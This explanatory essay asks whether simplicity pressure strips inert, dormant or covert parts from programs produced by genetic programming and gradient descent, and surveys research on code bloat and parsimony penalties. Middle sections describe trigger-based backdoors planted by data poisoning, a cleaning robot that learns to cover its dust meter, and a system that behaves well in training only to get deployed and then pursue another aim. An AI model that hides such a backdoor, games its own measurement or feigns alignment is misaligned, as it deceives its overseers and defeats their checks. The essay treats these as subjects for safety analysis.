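# Does simplicity pressure remove hidden, non-functional parts from optimised programs?

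## Unused, dormant and covert parts of an optimised program

An optimisation process can produce a program that nobody wrote. It scores candidate programs on example inputs, changes them, and keeps the changes that improve the score. Genetic programming (GP), a search method that breeds a population of small programs, has worked this way since the 1980s. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts the numbers inside one very large program.

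Programs produced this way often contain parts that do nothing on the examples. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recall that genetic programming researchers were baffled in the early 1990s when a substantial portion of evolved code seemed to play no role in what the programs did. Much of this code is clutter, but a part that does nothing on the examples may still act on some other input, and a behaviour can be deliberately hidden in a neural network in this way.

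Simplicity pressure is anything in an optimisation process that favours simpler solutions, whether an added penalty or a side effect of the method. Whether enough of it can be expected to remove a hidden part depends on what that part does during training. Judging this requires knowing how the two methods work.

### One generation of genetic programming

A program in GP is usually a tree. The inner nodes are functions such as + or ×, the leaves are variables and constants, and the computer evaluates the tree from the leaves up. The tree for (x + 1) − 0 has a minus sign at its root, with the sum x + 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

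*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) goes through a run small enough to check by hand. The goal is to find a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, a kind of task called symbolic regression. The system can build trees from x, constants between −5 and 5, and the four arithmetic operations. Division by zero returns 1, so no tree can crash. The run starts with four random trees.

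| Random tree | Equivalent to | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| 1 + (x × x) | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 17.98 |
| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | 28.7 |

The system evaluates a tree by running it on 21 values of x, from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and adding up the absolute errors. These inputs are the training cases, called fitness cases in GP, and the total error is the tree's fitness. The first tree misses the target by x² at each point, so its fitness is the sum of those squares, 7.7.

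Next, the system selects parents at random, with better trees more likely to be chosen. Any tree can still be chosen or passed over.

The selected trees then produce a new generation of four. One is a copy of (x + 1) − 0. Another comes from mutation, in which the system deletes a randomly chosen piece of a tree and grows a random piece in its place. Here it replaces the 2 in the third tree with x ÷ x, which always equals 1, and the error falls from 17.98 to 11.0. The last two come from crossover, which makes a new program by swapping pieces of code between two parents. The first crossover yields x − 0, which is worse than most of the previous programs. In the second, the subtree x + 1 from the best tree replaces the first x in 1 + (x × x). The child is 1 + ((x + 1) × x), which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. Its error is zero and the run stops.

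Real runs usually have populations in the thousands, typically produce about 90% of the children by crossover, and may never find an exact answer. But even this toy run has useless code in it. The best of the random trees subtracts 0 from its result, and so does its copy in the next generation. The perfect child lacks the "− 0" only because the crossover point happened to lie just below it.

### One step of gradient descent

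A neural network is also a formula, but its layout stays fixed and training changes only its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network influences another. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. At each step, the computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

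Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and its output is w × x. The only training example is x = 2, with a desired output of 6. The squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Its slope with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, w rises by 0.16 to 1.16 and the loss drops to about 13.5. Training a large network repeats this calculation for billions of weights at once, usually on a fresh batch of examples at each step. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the examples.

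Training a neural network by gradient descent involves no population and no crossover. The nearest counterpart to a subtree in genetic programming (GP) is a circuit, a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. People who think about AI safety still compare gradient descent to natural selection. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay drafted in 2022, treats the two as analogous because both are optimisation algorithms. GP deliberately imitates natural selection, and researchers can read its evolved code line by line, which they can't do in nature, so it is a good place to define the terms.

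### Introns

GP researchers borrowed the word *intron* from genetics. In 1995 Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, defined an intron as a block of code that does not affect the behaviour of the whole program on any of the fitness cases. Evolution finds many ways to build one:

- In 0 × (x + x), the sum x + x is an intron, because the product is 0 whatever the sum comes to.
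- In "if 2 = 1 then A, else x", the block A never runs.
- In y + (x − x), the second term always vanishes.
- A robot's instruction to move left and then right brings it back to where it was.

These examples differ in how well they withstand mutation. If a mutation turns x + x into x + 57 in the first one, the output is still 0, and the same is true whatever is written into the block A. But if a mutation turns x − x into x − 3, the output changes. Soule and Foster (1998) used this distinction in *Removal Bias*. They call code *inoperative* if deleting it (replacing it with an instruction that does nothing) leaves the output unchanged, and *inviable* if no replacement could change the output. The "− 0" in the toy run is inoperative but not inviable, since a mutation of that 0 into a 2 would ruin the tree's output. Everything inside an inviable block is also inviable, because changing an inner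 piece amounts to replacing the whole block with an altered version, which cannot change the output.

The difference matters because GP changes code at random. A crossover in inviable code cannot harm the program. This is part of one of the main explanations of bloat, the growth of programs without a matching gain in fitness.

### Idle everywhere, or idle only in training

All four examples above are idle on every input. Nordin and Banzhaf's definition refers only to the fitness cases, so they distinguish two kinds of intron. A *global* intron is idle on every valid input, while a *local* intron is idle on the current fitness cases but may act on some other input.

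Their illustration uses four training cases: the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the desired outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9. The obvious solution is x × x. Here is another: if x < 4, return x × x; otherwise return 0 + 0. On the training cases the condition always holds, so the second program also returns 0, 1, 4 and 9 and has a perfect score. Give it a 4 and it returns 0 where the right answer is 16. (Nordin and Banzhaf place the failure "above four", but 4 is not less than 4, so it begins at 4 itself.)

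The branch containing 0 + 0 is a local intron. Replacing it with 7, x × x or a thousand arbitrary nodes would not change the training score, just as replacing the sum in 0 × (x + x) would not. Selection therefore favours no particular content for that branch, whether right or wrong.

A local intron doesn't need an IF. The formula x × x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is also correct on inputs 0 to 3, because the long product is zero at each of them. At 4 the product is 24 and the formula returns 40. The code for the product runs on every training case but adds nothing to the result, so checking which code runs would not reveal the problem.

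Call a part *inert* if it affects the output on no valid input, which is what Nordin and Banzhaf mean by a global intron. Call it *dormant* if it has no effect on the training inputs but would change the output on some other input. (Some GP researchers use "dormant" for code that never runs during scoring, which is a different test, as the long product shows.)

Inert and dormant parts are easier to define than to tell apart by experiment. Nordin and Banzhaf measured introns by replacing each instruction of an evolved program, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing, and checking whether the outputs on the fitness cases changed. This check misses instructions that cancel in pairs, such as adding 1 to a stored number and then subtracting it. More importantly, it covers only the fitness cases, so an instruction it marks as an intron could be inert or dormant.

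A more recent method has the same limitation. To find the part of a tree that determines its behaviour, Banzhaf and Bakurov compute the output of every subtree on the training cases and replace large subtrees with the smallest ones whose outputs match. In the program above, this rule would replace the entire ten-node IF expression with the three nodes of x × x, since both produce 0, 1, 4 and 9. This repairs the program if the target is x². But if the target were a quantity that grows as x² and cuts out at 4, the IF program would be right and the same replacement would break it. Whether a dormant part does damage depends on what people want from the program outside training, and the training cases contain no information about that. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) still discusses unnecessary code that shows no effect in training and then fails on new cases.

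"No effect" is often a matter of degree, a complication that is more important for networks than for small trees. In *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1996) sorted introns into four types using the two distinctions above, and added a fifth for code with only a tiny influence. For example, if a program divides x − 2 by an extremely large number, the computer will almost always round the result to 0. Fitted constants can do the same thing. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) describes evolved formulas with branches "effectively switched off by fitted coefficients". A trained network consists almost entirely of fitted coefficients, few of them exactly zero, so anyone who calls part of it unused has chosen, explicitly or not, how small an effect counts as none.

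### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Imagine a network that reads road signs correctly unless the sign carries a small yellow square, in which case it reports a speed limit of 80. Written out as a program, it has the same shape as Nordin and Banzhaf's example:

- If x < 4, return x × x; otherwise return 0.
- If the sign has no yellow square, read the sign; otherwise report 80.

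Ordinary photographs correspond to the inputs 0 to 3. On them, the network scores the same as an honest sign reader, and the branch that reports 80 is dormant. Instead of a literal IF, the network has some weights that respond to yellow squares and others that turn that response into the wrong answer. The first group processes every photograph, just as the program tests x < 4 on every input, but its output is the same for all of the ordinary ones.

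A local intron in GP can arise by accident, but an attacker typically installs a backdoor on purpose, by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer. While those examples remain in the data, the backdoor lowers the loss, so it is not dormant. It becomes dormant, and comparable to the intron, only when training continues on data without the trigger. The same weights can therefore become dormant without changing, because "dormant" describes a relation between a part and a set of training inputs.

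### Parts that do useful work in training

Code that is in use can cause the same trouble as idle code. Nordin and Banzhaf compare x × x with a program that lists the answers: if x is 0 return 0, if x is 1 return 1, if x is 2 return 4, if x is 3 return 9, and otherwise return 0. Deleting the line for 2 makes the program fail a training case, so that line is not an intron. Yet when x is 4 the program returns 0 instead of 16, which is exactly as wrong as the IF program's answer.

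The list is just a poor generalisation. A harder case is a part that does well in training because it pursues a goal other than the one being scored. Suppose a cleaning robot is scored in training on how clean the floor is, and part of its controller steers it towards whatever lowers the reading on its own dust meter. In the training rooms, a lower reading means a cleaner floor. The part is active on every run, and the score would collapse without it. In a house where the robot can reach a cloth and cover the meter, the same part would steer it to the cloth.

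A *covert* part of a program helps to produce good behaviour in training while serving an aim that would show in other settings. AI safety researchers are most concerned about a system that behaves well in training because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it deployed, and that it can then pursue a different aim. The computation that works this out runs during training and helps to produce the answers that score well, so Nordin and Banzhaf's replacement test would classify it as in use.

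| Kind of part | On training inputs | On other inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | No effect | No effect | x + x in 0 × (x + x) |
| Dormant | No effect | Changes the output | The branch for x ≥ 4; a backdoor during training without its trigger |
| Covert | Improves the score | Serves another aim | The part that steers by the dust meter |

A single system can contain more than one of these kinds of parts. If the robot had a separate routine for handling cloths that never ran in the training rooms, that routine would be dormant, and the part that calls it would be covert.

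### Which pressure, on which part, by what mechanism

"Simpler" also has several meanings. Parsimony pressure in GP is an explicit preference for smaller programs in selection, where smaller usually means fewer nodes. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a reason for this preference, which is that a larger size limit admits more possible trees and so raises the risk of picking one that fits little beyond the training cases. Minimum description length (MDL) favours the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the model and then the data given the model. Weight decay favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring few weights or a short description. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* accepts that training very large networks favours simpler models in some sense, but doubts that the sense is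 description length.

The mechanisms of removal also differ. Selection can favour programs that lack the part over programs that have it. A penalty can shrink the part directly, a little at each step. Random changes can break a part that the score doesn't depend on. Training may also arrive at a different, simpler design that scores as well. The question therefore needs to specify the simplicity pressure, the kind of part it acts on, and the mechanism.

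In 1995, Nordin and Banzhaf recommended parsimony pressure because it could remove the local intron. They also warned that too much of it has unwanted effects, and suggested raising it towards the end of a run. The pressure would work by breaking ties between programs with equal scores. For example, x × x has three nodes and the IF program has ten, so a preference for small trees would select x × x. A program with an inert part can lose such a tie too, since the part affects only size and running time. But simply removing a covert part worsens the training score, so there is no tie to break. Simplicity pressure could displace a covert part only by outweighing that loss, or by favouring another design that does the same work without the hidden aim.

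## Why evolved programs fill with unused code

When nobody intervenes, programs in GP usually keep growing over a run, and most of the new code has no effect on the score. The scoring doesn't reward size, and researchers have proposed at least six explanations for the growth. They disagree about whether such code gives a program an advantage or just accumulates because nothing removes it. A tie-break in favour of small programs is enough to remove code that merely accumulates, but if the code brings an advantage, a simplicity pressure has to outweigh that advantage.

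### Protection from crossover

One explanation is that unused code protects programs from damage by crossover. Crossover cuts a program at a random point, so the more unused code the program contains, the less likely the cut is to hit something useful. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, traces the idea through Walter Tackett's 1994 thesis to Andrew Singleton. In 1995, Nordin and Banzhaf expressed it as a formula.

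Take a system that selects parents in proportion to their fitness, where higher is better. If a program has fitness f and the population average is f̄, selection alone multiplies the program's share of the population by f/f̄. Crossover then ruins some of the copies. Three things must happen for a copy to come to harm:

- Crossover must act on it. Call this probability pc.
- The cut must fall in active code, the code that affects the output on the fitness cases. If the program has total length Ca and active length Ce, the probability is Ce/Ca.
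- The swapped-in code must make the program worse. Call this probability pd.

Crossover therefore ruins a fraction pc × (Ce/Ca) × pd of the copies, and the program's share of the population changes by a factor of (f/f̄) × (1 − pc × (Ce/Ca) × pd). Selection alone would produce the same change in a program whose fitness was

fe = f − pc × f × (Ce/Ca) × pd.

Nordin and Banzhaf call fe the *effective fitness*. It slightly understates a program's prospects because crossover occasionally rebuilds a lost program from other parents. With pc = 0.9 and pd = 0.8, four programs compare as follows.

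| Fitness f | Active length Ce | Total length Ca | Effective fitness fe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 40 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 200 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 200 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 0.68 |

In the program of length 40, half of all crossover cuts hit active code, and crossover ruins 36% of the copies. Padding the same program with unused code to length 200 lowers the loss to about 7%. The padded program has a fitness of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the short one, but it leaves about 30% more intact copies.

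The program in the last row has ten fewer active nodes than the first program and a tenth less fitness, but it still outbreeds it. So the formula favours short active code as well as long idle code. Nordin and Banzhaf thought the pressure to shorten active code might be one reason evolved programs generalise, but they also saw a danger that evolution could settle on a short, incomplete solution.

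Their experiment showed both trends. They evolved a population of 2,000 programs for a register machine, a simple computer that adds, subtracts and multiplies a few stored numbers. The task was to reproduce a polynomial from ten examples. Between generations 2 and 7, the error fell quickly and program lengths changed little. Then the active code shrank. After that, the total length began to grow exponentially, while the active code stayed short and the average error kept falling. From about generation 15, crossover did less and less damage.

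A smaller observation in the same work supports this. When two instructions are idle only because they cancel each other, a cut between them stops them from cancelling. Such pairs made up a small proportion of the early code, and single instructions that did nothing by themselves soon replaced them. If idle code were only clutter, there would be no obvious reason for the kind that better withstands cuts to become more common.

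The formula treats both inert and dormant parts as padding, because Ce covers only code that matters on the fitness cases. A branch that would misbehave on unseen inputs therefore protects the program from crossover as well as x − x does, and better if crossover inside the branch is harmless. A covert part belongs to the active code. Crossover can disrupt it, so a shorter version scores better under the formula, but removing the part altogether lowers f.

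### Random damage and growth

If padding protects a program from crossover, it should also protect it from other random changes. Soule and Heckendorn tested this in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002) by forcing a fixed number of single-node mutations on each program. The programs grew faster. Swapping one node for another doesn't change a program's size, so the extra growth has to come from selection.

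The test depends on giving every program the same number of mutations. Consider two programs with 20 active nodes each, one 40 nodes long and the other 200. If each program receives two mutations, they hit active code an average of once in the short program and 0.2 times in the long one, so padding protects the active code. If each node instead mutates with a probability of 5%, both programs average one active hit, because the number of mutations rises in proportion to length. Soule and Heckendorn explain that padding therefore gives no protection under a fixed rate per node.

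Banzhaf and Bakurov found a similar effect. They ran tree GP 30 times on five regression datasets, with populations of 100, 100 generations and no limit on tree depth. One setting used crossover for 80% of the changes and mutation for 20%, and the other reversed these figures. They expected more crossover to produce more growth, but the trees grew larger under heavy mutation. They interpret this as a sign that mutation was the more destructive operator on these problems and that growth was a protective response to it.

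This is weaker evidence than Soule and Heckendorn's because the mutation operator is different and could itself cause some of the extra growth. Banzhaf and Bakurov's mutation replaces a whole subtree with a newly grown one. At least half the nodes in a tree of two-input functions are leaves, so the removed subtree is often a single node and its replacement may well be bigger.

Their runs also give a recent measure of how much evolved code is idle. Their subtree replacement reduces a tree to what they call its *exact phenotype*, and the exact phenotypes were 2 to 3 times smaller than the evolved trees. When they also allowed substitutes with slightly different outputs, the trees became 10 to 20 times smaller. The population's average score improved after this looser pruning, but the best programs got worse, and under the strongest pruning the best score barely improved over the run. Code with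 a small effect was therefore useful in the best programs.

The exact phenotypes shrank in the early generations and then grew, though much more slowly than the full trees. Nordin and Banzhaf's description of compact active code inside a growing program is therefore only roughly true here.

### Removal bias and the depth of the cut

Soule and Foster, who drew the distinction between inoperative and inviable code, proposed a different mechanism, *removal bias*. Suppose a tree contains an inviable subtree of 30 nodes. Nothing placed inside it can affect the output, so crossover can replace any part of it without harm. The part removed has at most 30 nodes, but the piece that replaces it can be any size. Children that escape damage can therefore lose only a limited number of nodes but gain any number, so on average they are larger than their parents.

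Protection favours programs that already have idle code, whereas removal bias makes idle code grow because of how surviving children are produced. Soule and Heckendorn also found support for removal bias. Crossover tended to harm fitness more when it removed a larger branch, while the size of the added branch was much more weakly related to the effect on fitness.

Both explanations assume that idle code drives growth. Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, tested this by preventing inviable code from spreading. The trees grew more, whereas they should have grown more slowly if the spread of inviable code were the main cause of growth. Luke concluded that inviable code becomes more common because the trees are getting larger.

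*Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (Luke, 2003) attributes program growth to how far from the root crossover or mutation changes the tree, rather than to introns. In a perfectly balanced tree of 127 nodes, replacing one of the two branches just below the root removes 63 nodes and probably ruins the program, while replacing a leaf removes one node and, on average, does much less harm. The children that survive therefore tend to be those that lost a small piece, and the piece they received in exchange was, on average, larger. Big parents also have more of their nodes far from the root, so random changes are less likely to ruin their children. Trees can grow this way even if every node does something.

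Luke's results and Soule and Heckendorn's seem to conflict because the experiments changed different things. Soule and Heckendorn increased the random damage to each program, and Luke stopped one kind of code from spreading. A larger tree draws mutations away from its active code and also moves the average mutation further from the root, so the padding and depth explanations both predict faster growth under forced mutation. Luke's 2000 experiment separates the two, and its results count against inviable code as the main cause.

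The broader idea behind protection, that selection favours programs that random changes seldom harm, still holds. Both inviable code and depth can make a program robust in this way. Harries and Smith (1998), in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, inserted artificial introns into trees to measure their effects and concluded that introns are one cause of growth but not the only one. Luke's 2003 argument is also limited to tree-based GP. Nordin and Banzhaf's experiment used register-machine programs, which are lists of instructions with no root, so the depth explanation does not apply to it as it stands.

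### More long programs than short ones

Langdon and Poli offered an explanation in 1998 that does not depend on programs being damaged. Late in a run, improvements become rare, and selection mostly passes on programs that equal the best score so far. The search then wanders among different programs that behave the same way. These programs have a minimum length but no maximum, and far more of them are long than short, so the search tends to drift towards longer programs.

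Long programs far outnumber short ones. With the four arithmetic functions and x as the only leaf, there are 4 possible trees with one function node, 320 with three and about 17.6 billion with ten. Most of them compute something useless, but lecture slides by Langdon from 2004 report that, above a threshold size, the proportion of programs that compute each function does not depend on length. This has been proved for linear programs such as machine code, and experiments support it for trees. So if one in a million programs of a certain size above the threshold solves a task, about one in a million programs of twice that size also solves it, which means there are far more solutions at the larger size.

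This *drift* still depends on selection, which keeps the population at the best score while program size varies. Tackett had found that growth increased in proportion to the strength of selection and stopped when fitness had no effect on selection. That result rules out repeated crossover alone as the cause, but it doesn't distinguish drift from protection or removal bias, which also need selection to weed out damaged children. If drift were the only cause, unused code would give no advantage, and a slight preference for the smaller of two equally fit programs would counteract the growth.

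Banzhaf and Bakurov's runs show some signs of such wandering. After 40 to 50 generations, each population of 100 programs had only about 15 to 25 distinct approximate phenotypes. With heavy mutation, nearly all the full trees differed from one another, so most of the variety was in how the trees expressed a small set of behaviours.

*Crossover bias*, which Dignum and Poli proposed in 2007, attributes program growth to crossover producing many small programs that perform too poorly to be selected. When two program trees swap subtrees, one gains as many nodes as the other loses, so crossover alone leaves the average size unchanged. But repeated swapping makes the sizes very uneven, producing many small trees and a few large ones. Suppose five trees end up with 1, 3, 5, 11 and 55 nodes, an average of 15. If the task needs at least ten nodes, selection discards the three smallest, and the remaining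 parents average 33. The next round of crossover spreads the sizes again around this higher average. This explanation does not depend on programs containing unused code. Dignum and Poli supported their model of program sizes with experiments, and showed that growth becomes more severe if crossover has time to spread the sizes before selection begins.

Tackett's own contribution was to demonstrate *hitchhiking* in program trees. Selection acts on whole programs, so useless code that happens to sit beside valuable code spreads with it. Researchers had already seen this effect in genetic algorithms that evolve strings of 0s and 1s, where good segments carried bad neighbours through the population and kept other good segments out. Hitchhiking explains how a particular piece of idle code becomes common, and dormant code could spread this way as easily as inert code. It does less to explain why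 programs keep getting longer, since valuable code can carry its neighbours just as well in programs of constant size.

### Growth without crossover

Several of these explanations depend on crossover, so one way to test them is to remove it. In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Ratle and Sebag used a system with neither crossover nor parent programs. It stores a set of probabilities for building each part of a formula. In every generation it builds 500 new formulas from scratch, then raises the probabilities of the choices found in the best two and lowers those found in the worst two. Ratle and Sebag gave this system and ordinary GP the same task, to find the law that describes how a spring and a damper in parallel respond to a constant force.

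With Ratle and Sebag's method, which builds each program anew, the average formula size stayed almost constant over 20 runs. In ordinary genetic programming, sizes fell at first and then rose exponentially. The better version of the method found the exact law in 5 of the 20 runs, so it could succeed without accumulating introns. The comparison does not show which explanation of growth is right, because building each program anew removes crossover and every other kind of random edit to an inherited program.

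Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, evolved lists of register instructions without crossover. They changed inherited programs only by adding or removing random instructions, with equal probability. They used populations of 256 for 200 generations and capped programs at 100 instructions. The programs grew consistently across 50 runs on each example problem, so crossover is not necessary for bloat, at least in linear programs.

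Huang and colleagues argue that programs grow because adding an instruction is more likely than removing one to bring a program closer to the nearest perfect program or leave it equally close. They measure this distance by the number of instruction edits separating the two programs. Suppose a machine has four registers, which are slots for stored numbers, and returns the contents of one of them. A random instruction added at the very end has a three in four chance of writing to a register that the output does not use, and so doing nothing. If all the existing instructions are active, removing any one of them changes what the program does.

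The proof is less secure than the experiment because it bounds only the worst possible error at each distance from a perfect program. Concluding that a lower bound also means a lower average error requires assuming that errors below the bound have similar distributions. The result also doesn't rule out the explanation that unused code protects programs. A random removal hits active code with probability Ce/Ca, just as a crossover does in Nordin and Banzhaf's formula, so a program with more unused code is again less likely to have damaged children.

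The counting argument in the same work suggests another explanation for Nordin and Banzhaf's short active code. A concise solution can be padded to a given length in more ways than a roundabout one, because it leaves more positions free for idle instructions. To compute x + 1, a program can use one instruction that adds 1 to x, or two that first calculate 0 + 1 and then add x. Huang and colleagues calculate that, among programs of equal length, random search is much more likely to find the concise version. Short active code inside a long program can therefore arise through drift, without any reward for protection, and Nordin and Banzhaf's curves alone cannot show which mechanism produced it.

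Some current systems replace random edits with edits by a language model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one such agent, which evolves programs for mathematical optimisation problems. On three problems, with three runs each, median growth was 4 to 16 lines, and between 35.6% and 45.2% of accepted edits did not make the program larger. Fitness had no correlation with length on a circle-packing problem, but longer programs did somewhat better on the two harder problems. These figures do not separate useful lines from idle ones, but the growth is far from exponential. One likely reason is that a language model chooses where to edit, so idle lines would not draw edits away from useful ones in proportion to their number.

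### Evolution over 100,000 generations

Most GP runs end after fifty or a hundred generations, which makes it hard to tell whether growth would ever stop. Langdon ran GP for up to 100,000 generations. The task was the six-input multiplexer, in which two of six binary inputs determine which of the other four the program should return. The trees used only the functions AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and crossover was the only source of change. The main runs had 500 trees each and ended when a tree reached a million nodes.

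Langdon tested every tree on all 64 possible inputs, so a part that had no effect in the tests has no effect on any valid input. The trees therefore could not contain dormant code. These runs show how inert code behaves but provide no direct evidence about backdoor-like branches.

In a typical run, the whole population first reached a perfect score in generation 312, but the trees kept growing. One tree from generation 500 had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 affected its output. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but all the active code in the population fitted within 721 positions near the root. Almost every tree shared the same 82 active nodes, which had stayed nearly unchanged for thousands of generations.

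Much of the surrounding code is idle because information is lost as it moves up a tree. Any logical function of two inputs discards some of their information, and after enough levels a subtree may return the same value in all 64 cases. Langdon calls such a subtree a *constant*. All the code beneath it is ineffective, and most changes to that code leave the subtree's value the same. This partly supports Luke's view that idle code results naturally from large trees, because deeper code has more functions between it and the output.

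The constants protected the core from nearly all crossover. Over the 500 generations after generation 312, crossover changed only code beneath a constant in 99.6% of children, and about 1.9 of these children per generation lost their perfect score. The other 0.4% came to two children per generation, of which an average of 0.8 lost their perfect score. Crossover was therefore about a hundred times as likely to do harm when it changed code that was not beneath a constant.

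Late in the same run, protection through sheer size had a larger effect than removal bias. Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored worse than their two perfect parents. About half were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 30% were larger, so harmful crossovers tended to remove more than they added. But in 90% of the failures that parent was itself smaller than average, and the gap between its size and the average was far bigger than the change in size from the crossover. Selection discarded these failures, and because most were the offspring of small trees, this raised the average size.

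The growth also stopped on its own. Once the trees are big enough, crossover rarely hits the core, and in many generations every tree has a perfect score. Selection has no effect in those generations, so the average size wanders up and down. Langdon estimates the size at which this begins from the expected number of hits. With N trees of size S and a core of c nodes, crossover hits a core about N × c/S times per generation, which falls below one when S exceeds N × c. In the first run, that threshold was 500 × 497, or 248,500 nodes.

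To look for this limit, Langdon ran ten populations of only 50 trees for 100,000 generations with no cap on size. The expected limit was about 25,000 nodes, but trees can exceed it: the largest reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. The populations later shrank, and at the end of each run the average size was at most 6% of that run's maximum. Across all the runs, the median of the average sizes was 42,507. Only two of the ten populations ever solved the problem, so the size of the core is partly a guess. Nordin and Banzhaf had reported exponential growth without limit in their longer runs, but Langdon's results suggest that the pressure to grow weakens when more padding can no longer make a difference.

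The programs keep their unused code even as the pressure fades. After thousands of generations, trees with a few hundred useful nodes still contained hundreds of thousands of useless ones. Chance sometimes made the trees smaller, but the smaller trees were again easier to damage, so selection drove their sizes back up.

### Idle code as raw material

Angeline took a favourable view of unused code in a 1994 chapter, *Genetic Programming and Emergent Intelligence*, and believes it was the first to connect the extra code in GP with introns. Angeline argues that introns emerge naturally from the process and protect the developing program, and that the word "bloating" reflects other researchers' dislike of them. Ratle and Sebag mention an observation that removing introns in every generation made GP perform significantly worse, which supports Angeline's view.

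Idle code may have a further benefit if evolution can later use it. The evidence comes mainly from Cartesian genetic programming, which represents a program as a fixed-length list of nodes, each taking its inputs from earlier ones. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Kocherovsky and Banzhaf, 2025) gives an example in which node 0 is x, node 1 is the constant 1, node 2 adds them, and node 3 multiplies node 2 by itself. The output comes from node 2, so the program returns x + 1 and node 3 is idle. If a mutation redirects the output to node 3, the program returns (x + 1)².

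While node 3 is inactive, mutations can rewrite it without changing the score. Changes that leave the score the same are called *neutral drift*. An experiment in *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) isolated drift in inactive nodes and found that it improved the search beyond what neutral changes to active nodes achieved. Miller and Smith (2006), in *Redundancy and Computational Efficiency in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, found that evolution worked best with extremely long lists in which more than 95% of the genes were inactive.

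Yet this form of GP has a reputation for avoiding bloat. The fixed list limits program size, but that cannot be the full explanation, because the active part could still grow to fill the list. Miller (2001), in *What Bloat?*, studied how program size varied on logic problems, and *Continuous On-line Evolution of Agent Behaviours with Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2014) attributes to Miller the view that inactive nodes are the main reason. They provide room for harmless variation, so equally good programs need not differ in how much useless code they execute. The question was still open enough for Turner and Miller (2014) to subtitle a paper "Why No Bloat?".

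For tree GP, Kocherovsky and Banzhaf still list several competing theories, and protection is a prominent one. Their example also shows that a part that is inert in one program can matter in the next. Node 3 does not affect the current program's output on any input, but a single mutation can make it the output of the next program.

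## What happens when evolved programs are penalised for size

Unused code helps protect a program against crossover, so a size penalty must outweigh that protection to remove it, and a penalty that large can also remove useful code. Such methods have been in use for three decades, but *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (Trujillo, 2026) still describes bloat as apparently built into any evolution guided by a fitness function, and existing remedies as ways to mitigate it.

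### Linear, lexicographic and description-length penalties

The simplest form of parsimony pressure subtracts a fixed amount P from a program's fitness for every node. With P = 0.001, a program of 100 nodes loses 0.1, and a change that adds 50 nodes has to raise the score by more than 0.05 to outweigh its penalty. Nordin and Banzhaf warn that P has to suit the problem. If the score moves in very small steps, the penalty for added nodes can outweigh improvements in the score, and if P is very high, the population collapses into short fragments.

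*Lexicographic* parsimony pressure, which Luke and Panait introduced in 2002, does not require a set trade-off between score and size. It ranks programs by score and uses size only to break ties, so it never sacrifices score for size. On the inputs 0 to 3, it picks x × x over Nordin and Banzhaf's ten-node IF program, which returns 0 for inputs of 4 or more. But it penalises size only when scores tie exactly, so on a task with continuous errors, a useless branch goes unpenalised if it happens to lower the total error from 0.5000 to 0.4999.

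Luke and Panait later compared nine ways of controlling size on four problems, combining each with a limit on tree depth. A depth limit and a size penalty together were generally more effective than either alone.

Minimum description length (MDL), which Iba, de Garis and Sato brought into GP in 1994, replaces the arbitrary weighting of size against error with a count of the bits needed to encode the program and correct its errors. Suppose each node takes 3 bits and each correction takes 8. Neither x × x nor the IF program needs corrections on the inputs 0 to 3, so their totals are 9 and 30 bits, and x × x scores better by 21 bits.

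If the inputs 4, 5 and 6 are added to the training data, with 0 as the right answer for each, the IF program still takes 30 bits, but x × x takes 9 + 24 = 33 bits because it needs three corrections. Three examples are enough to make the program with the branch shorter overall. MDL therefore favours removing the branch while it is dormant and keeping it once a few training cases depend on it.

In 1995, Zhang and Mühlenbein derived a similar fitness function from Bayesian statistics, with one term for error and one for complexity. Their method automatically adjusts the weight of the complexity term during a run, to get compact programs without losing the variety the population needs to reach the desired accuracy. They used it to evolve small neural networks for a medical diagnosis problem and some benchmark tasks.

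Description length may be better for choosing among finished programs than for guiding the search. *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions* (2026) tested both uses. Performance on test data was better than with the baseline of standard statistical criteria when the search optimised accuracy and program length, and description length was used only to pick the final formula. When description length was the only measure of fitness, the search often settled too early on overly simple models. One likely reason is that no program fits the data well early in a run, so a tiny formula with many errors can have the shortest total description.

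### Holding the average size steady

A fixed penalty P on program size can be too weak in one generation and too strong in the next. *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) shows how to recalculate P during a run using Price's theorem from evolutionary biology. The theorem describes how the average value of a trait in a population changes through selection and other factors (Mann, *The Price Equation Since Price*).

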